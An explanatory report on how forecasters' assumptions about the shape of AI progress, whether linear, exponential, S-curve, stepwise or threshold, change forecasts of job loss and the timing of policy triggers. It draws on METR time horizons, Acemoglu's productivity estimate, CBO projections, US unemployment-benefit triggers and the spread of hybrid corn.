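# How the assumed shape of AI progress changes impact forecasts and policy triggers

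## From AI capability to jobs, and what a policy trigger is

To forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect jobs, forecasters take a measurable quantity, such as the share of office work that AI performs, and project it forward. They have to assume a path shape, which is the form of the curve between today's value and the future one. Some assume a straight line, while others assume a curve that speeds up and later levels off, a series of jumps, or a long quiet stretch that ends once AI becomes cheap or reliable enough. People who accept the same data can therefore disagree by many years about when a given number of jobs will be lost. Legislators face the same disagreement when they write a trigger, a rule fixed in advance that starts a policy when a measured quantity passes a set value.

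Suppose a statistics office measures once a year what share of a country's office work AI does. The numbers here are made up, and the readings are rounded to whole percentages.

| Path shape | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 8 | Passes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4% | not by year 8 |
| Linear | 2% | 3% | 4% | 9% | year 9 |
| S-curve | 2% | 3% | 4% | 22% | between years 5 and 6 |
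| Threshold | 2% | 3% | 4% | 45% | between years 6 and 7 |

In the stepwise row, the share makes two small jumps and then stays flat for a long time. In the S-curve row, it rises toward a plateau of 60%. In the threshold row, it rises by one percentage point a year until shortly after the sixth reading, when AI becomes cheaper than staff and firms switch quickly. Nobody could tell from the first three readings which row the country is in, and ordinary survey error would make it even harder.

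Suppose the labour ministry wants a retraining programme running before AI does 10% of office work, and needs two years to build one. The 10% is its harm limit, the level of damage that a policy is meant to be in place before. The two years are its lead time, the gap between a trigger firing and the policy taking effect. After the third reading, the ministry can wait four years on the straight line but only about four months on the S-curve. The threshold row is harder, because the ministry would have to start between years 4 and 5, when the readings are still climbing a point a year, exactly as on the straight line. On the stepwise row, it would have spent money preparing for job losses that had not come by year 8, which is a false alarm.

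### The shapes

A linear path rises by the same amount in each period, like a bath filling from a tap that nobody touches.

An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up, then slows as it nears a ceiling. A rumour in a school spreads this way. Early on, each child who knows it tells a few others, so the number who know rises by roughly the same percentage every hour. This is an exponential path, which has a constant doubling time. The spread stops speeding up at the inflection point, and within a day or two nearly everyone has heard the rumour and hardly anyone is left to tell. Many exponential paths are the early part of an S-curve whose ceiling is still far off.

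A stepwise path consists of flat stretches broken by jumps. Rent under a yearly lease, for example, stays the same for twelve months and then changes on renewal day.

On a threshold path, little happens until an underlying cause passes a critical value. For example, a river can rise an inch an hour behind a levee while the street stays dry, until the water tops the levee and the street floods. On a chart, the flood looks much the same as a rent increase, because both lines stay flat and then jump. But measuring the river gives hours of warning, whereas last month's rent doesn't help a tenant predict the rent at the next renewal. Much of the difficulty in designing a trigger for AI and jobs is finding out whether AI's effects on jobs have an underlying cause that can be measured in advance.

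### From capability to jobs

There are several steps between a better AI model and a lost job. Capability is what AI systems can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses them for it. If using AI for a task is profitable after counting the cost of checking the result, firms may adopt it. Adoption, which economists also call diffusion, is the share of firms, workers or tasks that use the technology. It can lead to displacement, the loss of existing jobs because AI does the work, not counting any new jobs created. Displaced workers then find other work, perhaps at lower wages, or become unemployed or leave the labour force.

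Forecasters disagree mostly about which steps from AI capability to job loss will happen. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes two groups, the "alarmed" and the "patient". The alarmed, who include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expect AI to handle most white-collar tasks within about a decade, employers to adopt it fast, and too few new jobs to replace those lost. The patient, who include the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that AI still fails at long, complex tasks, that it is not reliable enough to work unsupervised, and that firms take years to reorganise around it. Someone could agree with the alarmed about capability but expect adoption to be slow, as the patient do.

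Each link can also have its own path shape, and the shape can change from one link to the next.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress comes as abrupt jumps across narrow sets of tasks (crashing waves) or as steady gains across many tasks at once (rising tides). It draws on more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged AI answers to text-based tasks from the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of answers usable without edits rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by about the same margin on short and long tasks, which is the rising-tide pattern, and the researchers infer that governments still have time to prepare. Measured capability depends heavily on the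 test, however. Tawil cites two results from March 2026. On a set of professional tasks built by OpenAI, expert judges rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time. On multi-day freelance projects, the best system that ScaleAI had tested matched the human standard in about 4% of cases.

A smooth rise in AI capability, or a smooth fall in its price, can still produce a jump in how much work firms give to AI. Suppose a clerk costs a firm $40 for a certain task, while AI costs $44, including checking, and gets 10% cheaper each year. The firm has no reason to switch this year, but next year AI will cost $39.60, and the firm will have a reason to hand over every task of that kind. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves this pattern for a simple cost model, in which the cheapest division of work between people and AI changes in discrete steps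 at cost thresholds. The proof applies to a firm with no binding constraints. Real firms face licensing rules, contracts and switching costs, which delay the jump or make it more gradual.

Reliability can work the same way. Tawil points out that a model that is right 99% of the time may still need a person to check all of its output, which cancels most of the saving. If errors become rare or predictable enough for the firm to stop checking everything, the cost of using AI drops all at once, even if the model has improved only slightly.

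Adoption tends to smooth the effects out again, because firms differ in their wages, the state of their data and the length of their contracts, and so adopt AI in different years. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), an economic model of AI's spread, accordingly lets adoption happen in jumps within a firm while the national total follows a smooth S-curve. The smoothing fails if many firms adopt together, which is possible when they all rent the same few models at the same prices. There is also dispute over how quickly the total rises. Tawil recalls that factories took more than forty years to redesign their floors around electric power. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of US workers using general-purpose AI at 30% in December 2024 and 46% by mid-2025. Both can be true, since starting to use a chatbot takes far less time than rebuilding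 a factory.

The effect of AI adoption on jobs depends on how firms use the technology. In Tawil's example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one person to watch them, so output per worker rises and employment falls. The shop might have kept everyone if cheaper service had brought in enough new customers. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, describes how the change could be sudden. In its model, firms of people stop gaining from size at some point because colleagues lose track of one another's work. Today's AI agents also coordinate poorly, so AI enters firms alongside people and displaces them gradually. Past a critical level of coordination, however, a larger AI firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. AI-heavy firms can then outcompete human ones, and people lose their jobs when their firms close.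 Imas, Koh and Legg stress that these results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts, but the model shows how steady employment figures could precede an abrupt change.

The last link also has a bottleneck, because retraining courses have limited places and a queue forms when workers are displaced faster than the courses can take them. Levy Yeyati compares two S-curves that eventually automate the same number of jobs. One takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption, and the other takes 4.4 years. In his model, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good on the slow path and 26% on the fast one. He fitted the model to the 8% benchmark, while the 26% follows from his assumptions about retraining capacity, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

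Evidence on how AI affects employment is thin so far. Bengio and colleagues report that national studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and overall employment, while several other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Brookings, a Washington think tank, judged the research inconclusive in a 2026 review and noted that the effects of earlier technologies took years or decades to appear in economic data. Flat employment in 2026 is therefore consistent with all four rows of the table.

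### The parts of a trigger

American unemployment insurance already has a trigger. Under a 1970 law, the Extended Benefits programme automatically lengthens payments in any state where unemployment is high. It has all the parts that a trigger for AI job loss would need.

The indicator is the quantity that the trigger depends on. Here it is the insured unemployment rate, which is roughly the share of covered workers who are claiming benefits. The level is the value that sets the trigger off. The Department of Labor's *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2016), a federal rule, describes a test in which the rate must be at least 5% and also at least 120% of its average over the same weeks in the previous two years. The second condition, known as the look-back, is meant to lengthen benefits only when joblessness is both high and getting worse.

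Because of the look-back, the trigger depends on the path of a state's rate as well as its current level. A state with rates of 2%, 2% and then 5% easily meets the test. A state whose rate climbs steadily from 4.4% to 4.8% to 5.2% is above the required level, but its rate is only 113% of its recent average, so the trigger doesn't activate. States may adopt additional tests that catch some such cases. The basic test suits a recession, which arrives fast, better than it suits a slow and steady loss of work.

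A trigger also needs a rule for how long the indicator must stay past the level, or one bad week could set it off. Extended Benefits averages the indicator over 13 weeks, so a one-week spike raises the average by only a thirteenth of its size. This also delays the trigger, since a real surge takes several weeks to pull the average up.

The response is the action that follows when a trigger is met. According to the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Extended Benefits*, workers who have used up their regular benefits can get up to 13 more weeks, or up to 20 in some states when unemployment is extremely high. The lead time is short. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Extended Benefit Periods*, the longer benefits start in the third calendar week after the week the indicator meets the threshold. This is possible because the offices, claim files and payment system already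 exist, and the trigger only extends a payment people were already getting. A new agency or a network of training colleges would take far longer to set up.

The last part of a trigger is the rule for switching it off. Extended Benefits end about three weeks after the indicator stops qualifying, but once the programme has switched on or off, it must stay that way for at least 13 weeks, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. A poor rule for switching off can do as much harm as switching on late. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States*, written during the pandemic recovery of 2021, describes benefits ending in many states while large numbers of workers still relied on them, and attributes this to a Reagan-era change to the trigger.

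The choice of indicator has also caused trouble. In the recession of the early 1990s, the insured rate failed to trigger the programme in many states because it counted too few of the unemployed. Congress responded in 1992 by letting states add a test based on the total unemployment rate, which comes from a household survey and includes jobless people who are not claiming benefits. The usual threshold for that test is 6.5%, averaged over three months, again with a look-back.

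### Writing the rule before the shape is known

Lawmakers are drafting policy triggers for AI. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden and other Senate Democrats released in October 2026 would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks, up from the usual maximum of 26, when unemployment reaches 8.5%. Blake (2026), who covered the bill for Newsweek in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, noted that AI had not yet displaced workers on a large scale and that the bill was unlikely to pass a Senate where Democrats lack a majority. In the House, Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announced a bill that would tax large AI companies to pay for public jobs, with a trigger that raises the tax rate as unemployment rises.

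Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A trigger partly resolves this, because legislators can decide on the response now and have it take effect when an indicator reaches a set level. They still have to guess the shape of AI progress, since any level they choose allows enough time on some paths and too little on others. Some help for workers needs no trigger. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss does not justify withholding policies that would help workers today.

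Both bills use unemployment as their trigger, but unemployment responds to AI only after firms have adopted it and let people go. That delay may be tolerable for longer benefit payments, which have a lead time of weeks. On any path that rises quickly, it is a serious handicap for Casar's public jobs programme, which has to find projects and hire people. An earlier indicator, such as adoption, would give more notice but also more false alarms, because firms can adopt AI without cutting staff.

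The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have given up looking for work. In Levy Yeyati's fast transition scenario, about a quarter of displaced workers end up in that group, compared with 8% in the slow one. The rate would therefore understate the damage most when a government has the least time to respond.

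## Straight-line forecasts: equal amounts or equal percentages each year

The simplest path a forecaster can assume is the linear one, y = a + rt, where a is today's value, r is the amount added each year, and t is the number of years from now. In the earlier office-work example, a share of 4% that rises by one percentage point a year reaches 4 + (1 × 6) = 10% in six years.

Economists rarely argue that AI's effects will follow a straight line. More often, the line comes from someone dividing an economist's estimate of AI's total effect over a decade by ten, to get a yearly figure to compare with ordinary growth.

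### Ten-year totals divided by ten

The best-known example starts from a calculation by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates how much AI will add to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He uses Hulten's theorem, which implies that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the economy-wide gain is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them. For instance, cutting costs by a tenth on tasks that make up a twentieth of the economy raises productivity by about 0.5%.

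MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024) lists the studies by other researchers that Acemoglu took his inputs from. About 20% of US job tasks are exposed to AI. Of the computer-vision tasks that AI could eventually take over, firms could profitably automate about 23% within ten years, and Acemoglu applies that figure to all exposed tasks. AI saves about 27% of labour costs where firms use it. Labour is a little over half the cost of a typical task, so the total cost of the task falls by about 15%.

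Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of tasks, and 15% of that is about 0.7%. Acemoglu then lowers this to a productivity gain of about 0.5% over ten years, because the experiments behind the cost figures used tasks that are easy to learn, and he expects smaller savings on harder ones. He expects GDP to rise by more, between 1.1% and 1.6%, because better productivity also attracts investment.

The productivity gain is about 0.05% a year if it is spread evenly over ten years. US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, so AI would add about one-fortieth of the usual yearly gain.

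Hulten's theorem only compares an economy before a change with the same economy after it, so it doesn't imply that the gain arrives in equal yearly portions. Suppose the cumulative gain doubled every year and reached the same 0.5% in year ten. It would be less than 0.02% in year five and 0.25% in year nine. An official who expected a straight line would look for 0.25% in year five, find almost nothing, and conclude that AI had disappointed, even though the ten-year forecast was on course. The last year would add 0.25 percentage points, five times the yearly gain on the straight line.

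The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), whose projections Congress uses to write budgets, makes a similar assumption. Its forecast includes an extra 0.1 percentage point of productivity growth a year from AI over the coming decade (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). The figure covers businesses outside farming, about three-quarters of the economy. The CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1% higher than it would have been without AI (Bove, 2026, *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*).

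The CBO justifies its slow and steady path by saying that such technologies "typically take years to integrate into business processes", as quoted in Quartz. CBO (2026) projects that unemployment will fall from 4.6% in 2026 to 4.2% by 2032, so its main projection shows no sign of mass job displacement. But Bove reports that the CBO also names growth from AI as one of the main uncertainties in the forecast. Douglas Elmendorf, who ran the CBO from 2009 to 2015 and co-wrote the fiscal policy paper, told The Center Square in July 2026 that he would now include a bigger boost from AI, though he didn't think anybody could know the right number.

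Current data can't show which path AI's effect on productivity is following. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had a small effect on national productivity growth so far and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. A gain of 0.05% or 0.1% a year would be very hard to see in such figures, and so would the early years of a much steeper path.

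### A constant addition to the growth rate

Dynan and colleagues look further ahead, over thirty years, and present four illustrative scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the first three, AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth on top of the CBO's forecast. In the fourth, it adds a full point. The first two scenarios have no job losses. In the third, 2% fewer people work, or about 3 million at any given time, and in the fourth, 6% fewer do.

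Adding a constant amount to GDP's annual growth rate produces a gain that is slightly faster than linear, because each year's growth builds on the last. In the 0.5-point scenarios, GDP ends up about 5% higher than otherwise after one decade, 10% after two and 16% after three. Equal yearly additions would give 15% after three decades. The difference is small because something that grows by 0.5% a year takes about 139 years to double. The gap widens quickly when the doubling time is short compared with the forecast period, as it is for several measures of AI capability.

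Job loss is also gradual in the scenarios. In the third, the unemployment rate ends up one percentage point higher and the share of adults in the labour force one point lower after a decade. Dynan and colleagues assume that these losses come at a moderate pace as productivity rises, and they say that a faster change would be more disruptive and bring more pressure for a policy response. Spread evenly, the rise in unemployment is a tenth of a point a year, the smallest change the published rate can show. If the whole rise came in the last two years of the decade, unemployment would climb by half a point a year after eight years in which the government saw no increase.

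There is a reasonable case for the small numbers. Dynan and colleagues mention the economist Charles Jones's finding that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even though major technologies arrived throughout that period. AI might replace older sources of growth as they fade, leaving the overall growth rate almost unchanged. But this argument is about the whole economy, and many jobs could still be lost along the way, as the history of any declining occupation shows.

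### Equal percentages: the exponential path

The formula for an exponential path is y = a × 2^(t/d), where a is again today's value and d is the doubling time. If the value starts at one hour and doubles every four months, it doubles three times a year, reaching 8 hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three.

On an ordinary chart, this exponential curve stays nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where the steps from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8 all have the same height, it is a straight line. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log₂ y = log₂ a + t/d, which has the same form as y = a + rt, with a slope of 1/d. Extending an exponential trend therefore means continuing a straight line, just as dividing a ten-year total by ten does. The two methods differ only in the scale of the vertical axis.

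### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used exponential trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

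METR first hires skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. The 2026 version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks.

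Next, each AI model attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results to estimate the model's chance of success at any task length. The curve has the same mathematical form as the S-curve of a spreading technology, but it falls as tasks get longer instead of rising over time. A model might succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, two hours in this example.

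A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than succeeding half the time on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours in the earlier version of the test. It succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

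Finally, METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, and METR reports three values for it, depending on how far back the fit goes. The last two columns below are calculated from those values. The dates show when the line would reach 167 hours, about one month of full-time work. They start from Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model in that release, which Anthropic launched in November 2025 and which had a horizon of 320 minutes.

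| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon of one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The first row uses the well-known seven-month doubling time, and the second uses a doubling time of about four months. All three lines are exponential, but their dates for the same milestone span 17 months.

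Linear and exponential forecasts are much further apart. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes when it came out in March 2023. A linear trend from there to Claude Opus 4.5 rises by about ten minutes a month and would reach a one-month horizon around 2108. METR compared linear, exponential and faster-than-exponential fits on models up to March 2025 and found the exponential much better than the other two. Still, the example shows how much a forecast depends on the type of curve the forecaster chooses, even before any new data comes in.

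METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a gap of about two doublings, or nine months of progress on the four-month trend. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the new set lowered the scores of old models and raised those of recent ones. METR's researchers put the most trust in the long-run slope and the least in any single model's position.

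In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the rest. When a model solves most of the longest tasks in a test, the test can show that the model's horizon is long but can't measure it precisely.

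### The same progress on different measures

Much of the argument about whether AI progress is linear or exponential is about which quantity to plot. Suppose seven successive models each have twice the time horizon of the last, and suppose for simplicity that a model solves every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. Two laboratories test the models on ten tasks each. The first uses tasks of 1, 2, 4 minutes and so on, doubling up to 512 minutes. The second uses tasks of one hour, two hours and so on, up to ten hours.

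| Model's time horizon | Score on tasks that double in length | Score on tasks an hour apart |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 50% | 0% |
| 32 minutes | 60% | 0% |
| 64 minutes | 70% | 10% |
| 128 minutes | 80% | 20% |
| 256 minutes | 90% | 40% |
| 512 minutes | 100% | 80% |
| 1,024 minutes | 100% | 100% |

On the doubling tasks, the score rises by ten points with each model until it reaches 100%. On the hourly tasks, it stays at zero, then doubles with each model until it also reaches 100%. Both columns show the same models, so the difference comes entirely from the spacing of the tasks.

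The lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, from seconds to many hours, and successive models have raised their raw scores at a fairly steady rate. On tasks spaced this way, steady gains in score produce exponential growth in the time horizon. The exponential isn't an illusion, because task length in human hours is a real quantity with a natural zero. But "AI is improving exponentially" and "AI gains a few points a year" can describe the same results.

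The last row also shows the difficulty behind METR's 16-hour warning. On the doubling tasks, models with horizons of 512 and 1,024 minutes get the same score, so someone who saw only the scores might think that progress had stopped.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has built a measure that avoids this problem by joining many tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, take 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. They give each model a single capability number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and fit them so that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve in the gap between the two:

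score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here e is about 2.718, and α sets how steeply the score rises. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit doesn't use release dates, yet the capability of the leading models rises along a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

Ho and colleagues then compared their scale with METR's time horizons and found that the horizon in minutes closely matches e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability on their scale. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which corresponds to a horizon of just under 4 minutes, close to METR's own figure. If capability rises by 0.55 a year, it reaches 2.15, 2.70 and 3.25 over the next three years, and the horizon grows to 29 minutes, 3.6 hours and 28 hours. The horizon is therefore multiplied by 7.6 each year, doubling about every four months. On a hypothetical benchmark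 with a difficulty of 2.15 and a steepness of 4, models at these four capability levels would score 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%. The same progress is linear on the capability index, exponential in time horizon, and an S-curve on the benchmark.

Describing an AI model with one number is a strong simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Their formula overrates some models on a coding benchmark and underrates others. But it predicts scores fairly well on average, which is enough for a question about the shape of a trend.

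The definition of success can also change the measured speed of progress. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online essay that uses METR's human timings, replaces the fixed 50% success mark with a comparison against people, who also fail more often on longer tasks. It uses the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than a human. That length has doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The comparison makes sense for an employer choosing between a person and a machine. But the result depends on how often paid testers failed, and METR's researchers say those testers often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty.

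Forecasts of job loss depend on which column of the table the economy resembles. If the tasks that make up office work vary in length the way the first laboratory's do, AI takes over work at a steady pace as its time horizon doubles every few months, and a linear forecast of displacement might do well. If most paid work consists of tasks that take between one and ten hours, AI can do very little of it for years, then most of it within about a year. Nobody has measured the distribution of task lengths well enough to say which is closer. In a study of text-based work tasks by Mertens and colleagues, the share of usable answers rose by about two percentage points a quarter, which points towards the steady version.

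### Where each kind of line breaks

Extended as a straight line, that two-point rise would take the success rate to 100% in mid-2029 and then to 102%. A success rate has to flatten out before it passes 100%, as does any share of tasks, firms or workers, so a linear path cannot continue indefinitely.

More often, linear forecasts are too low because they leave out compounding. Acemoglu's total is a product of three numbers, and he fixes all of them at values from studies of 2023 and 2024. Better and cheaper AI would raise the share of exposed tasks, the share worth automating and the saving on each. If, for illustration, each of the three doubled, to 40%, 46% and 30%, the total would rise eightfold, from about 0.7% to 5.5%. Acemoglu told MIT that critics could fairly say that his inputs were too modest or that he had left out something important, and he did leave out AI that predicts the shapes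 of proteins.

Slow adoption helps keep a linear forecast accurate. However fast AI capabilities double, they add nothing to productivity until firms use them, and according to the Federal Reserve paper, most firms have barely started using AI. The CBO's 0.1 point could therefore hold for several years even if productivity later turns sharply upward.

Exponential forecasts go wrong by ignoring limits. Extending the fastest doubling time in METR's data, 89 days, for five years from Claude Opus 4.5 gives a time horizon of about 8 million hours at the end of 2030, or some 4,000 years of full-time work by one person. It is hard to say what such a task would be. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks. Projects that last many months usually involve several people who talk to one another and change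 the goal along the way. METR has no tasks of that kind, so a forecast can extend to lengths at which the time horizon no longer has a clear meaning.

One argument for the line bending upwards first is that an AI that could do anything a person can do, for as long as needed, would have an infinite time horizon. To get there, the horizon would at some point have to grow faster than any exponential. METR considers this plausible but notes that there is little data on it. In one well-known forecasting model, changing a single parameter that controls this effect moves the forecast for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

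The other mistake is to read the time horizon as a forecast for jobs. METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, and agents do worse on messier work. A 50% success rate is useless for some jobs, and METR's researchers mention work that would need 98% or more before anyone automated it. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work that firms can hand over. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen and clicking on things than for software.

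On an exponential path, even a hundredfold gap gives the people who do that work only temporary protection. A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings, so if horizons for screen work also double every seven months, they would match today's software horizons in three to four years, or in about two years on the four-month trend. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, which gives the assumption some support. Whether firms would then use the technology is a separate question, and the share that do cannot exceed 100%, however long time horizons become.

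## S-curves: how earlier technologies spread, and how AI compares

Economists who have tracked earlier technologies have mostly found that adoption follows an S-curve as it rises to a ceiling. A legislator can learn little about timing from that shape alone, because some technologies spread much faster than others. Among Iowa's farmers, adoption of a new kind of corn seed took about four years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, while adoption of electric power in American factories took about thirty.

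### Where the S comes from

Suppose a town has 1,000 firms, 10 of them use AI, and firms adopt it from one another. Each user would lead one other firm to adopt AI every two years if all the firms it dealt with were non-users. Some of those firms already use AI, so the number of new users in a year is 0.5 × (current users) × (share of firms without AI). That is about 5 new users a year when there are 10 users, 125 when there are 500, and about 5 again when there are 990.

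Some firms may never adopt, so the general version needs a ceiling. Let y be the share of firms that have adopted, K the share that eventually will, and k the speed of the contagion. Then y rises at the rate

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/K)

To turn this rule into dates, take the ratio of firms that have adopted to firms that still will, r = y/(K − y). Differentiating r and substituting the rule gives dr/dt = k × r. The ratio therefore follows an exponential path, r = e^(k(t − t₀)), where t₀ is the date at which r equals 1 and half of the eventual adopters have adopted. Since y = K × r/(1 + r), the share itself follows the logistic curve:

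y = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

K sets the height of the curve, k its steepness and t₀ the time of its inflection point, when y is half of K. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/k years, which is nearly nine years in the town, where k is 0.5. The logarithm of r rises in a straight line with slope k, so a forecaster who extends a logistic curve is again extending a straight line on a special scale.

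Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, credits the economist Edwin Mansfield with bringing this contagion model from epidemiology to the study of new technologies. Sutch also cites the economist Paul David's warning that many other models fit the same data. For example, adoption can follow an S-curve even among firms that never talk to one another, if their costs differ and they adopt one after another as the price falls.

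The pure contagion model also has an odd property, which is that a technology with no users never gains any. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass fixed this by adding influence from outside. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, his rule is

dF/dt = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

The coefficient p stands for outside influence, such as advertising, news coverage or an order from head office, and q stands for imitation. If p is zero, the rule becomes the logistic one, with q in place of k. If there are no users at the start, the solution is F = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t)).

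With p (outside influence) at 0.02 and q (imitation) at 0.4, adoption is fastest after about seven years. Raising p to 0.1 shortens that to less than three years. If outside influence is stronger than imitation, the curve has no slow start and no upward bend to wait for.

### Hybrid corn

Economists' standard example of an S-curve is hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines and which yields more than ordinary corn. In his doctoral thesis, *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in 31 US states. He dated the start in each state to the year when the hybrid share reached 10% of its ceiling. The fourth column below applies the 4.4/k rule to his values of k.

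| State | Start | Speed (k) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 10.2 | 65% |
| Kentucky | 1940 | 0.59 | 7.4 | 90% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

Griliches attributed most of these differences to profit. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each climate and soil, and seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most seed. Georgia's farmers started twelve years after Iowa's largely because nobody sold a hybrid that suited Georgia before the mid-1940s.

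Farmers adopted hybrid corn faster where they stood to gain more from it. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reported that hybrids raised yields by 15% to 20% almost everywhere, which meant more extra bushels on land that was already productive. Adoption levelled off at a low share of corn land on the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, where hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated fields.

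The fits are less encouraging for forecasters than they look. Griliches fitted most of his curves to adoption that was well advanced or complete, and he chose each ceiling by trying values until the points lay on a straight line. Where adoption was still under way, his ceiling estimates were unstable. In 1957 he estimated ceilings of 53% for Louisiana and 60% for Mississippi, but three years later he expected the South to settle at around 70% to 80%.

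Griliches later remarked that time in his curve was essentially exogenous, meaning that adoption in the formula follows the same path over time whether or not the seed gets better or cheaper. Hybrid seed did keep improving, and AI is improving much faster.

He also noted that the sum of several logistic curves usually isn't logistic, though it comes close if the curves are similar. A national AI figure combines businesses as different as software companies and construction firms.

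Sutch disputes the part about profit. In Iowa's official field trials, hybrids almost always yielded more than ordinary corn, but he argues that in 1936 the extra corn did not clearly make them the better buy. He credits the early spread to a long campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company and kept a financial interest in it. The droughts of 1934 and 1936 then led many more farmers to adopt hybrids, because one hybrid variety withstood them conspicuously well.

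Hybrids went from 0.1% of US corn acreage in 1933 to 96.3% in 1960, and both accounts fit that curve. In Bass's terms, Sutch gives more weight to p, the effect of outside influence, and less to farmers' profit calculations. If he is right, a forecaster who predicted the speed of adoption from profitability alone would have failed to predict the early adoption. The same could happen with AI if governments or boards push firms to adopt it before it is profitable.

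### Longer lags in other countries and technologies

Looking beyond corn, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies over two centuries, including ones in transport, steel, electricity and computing. The average lag between invention and adoption was 45 years.

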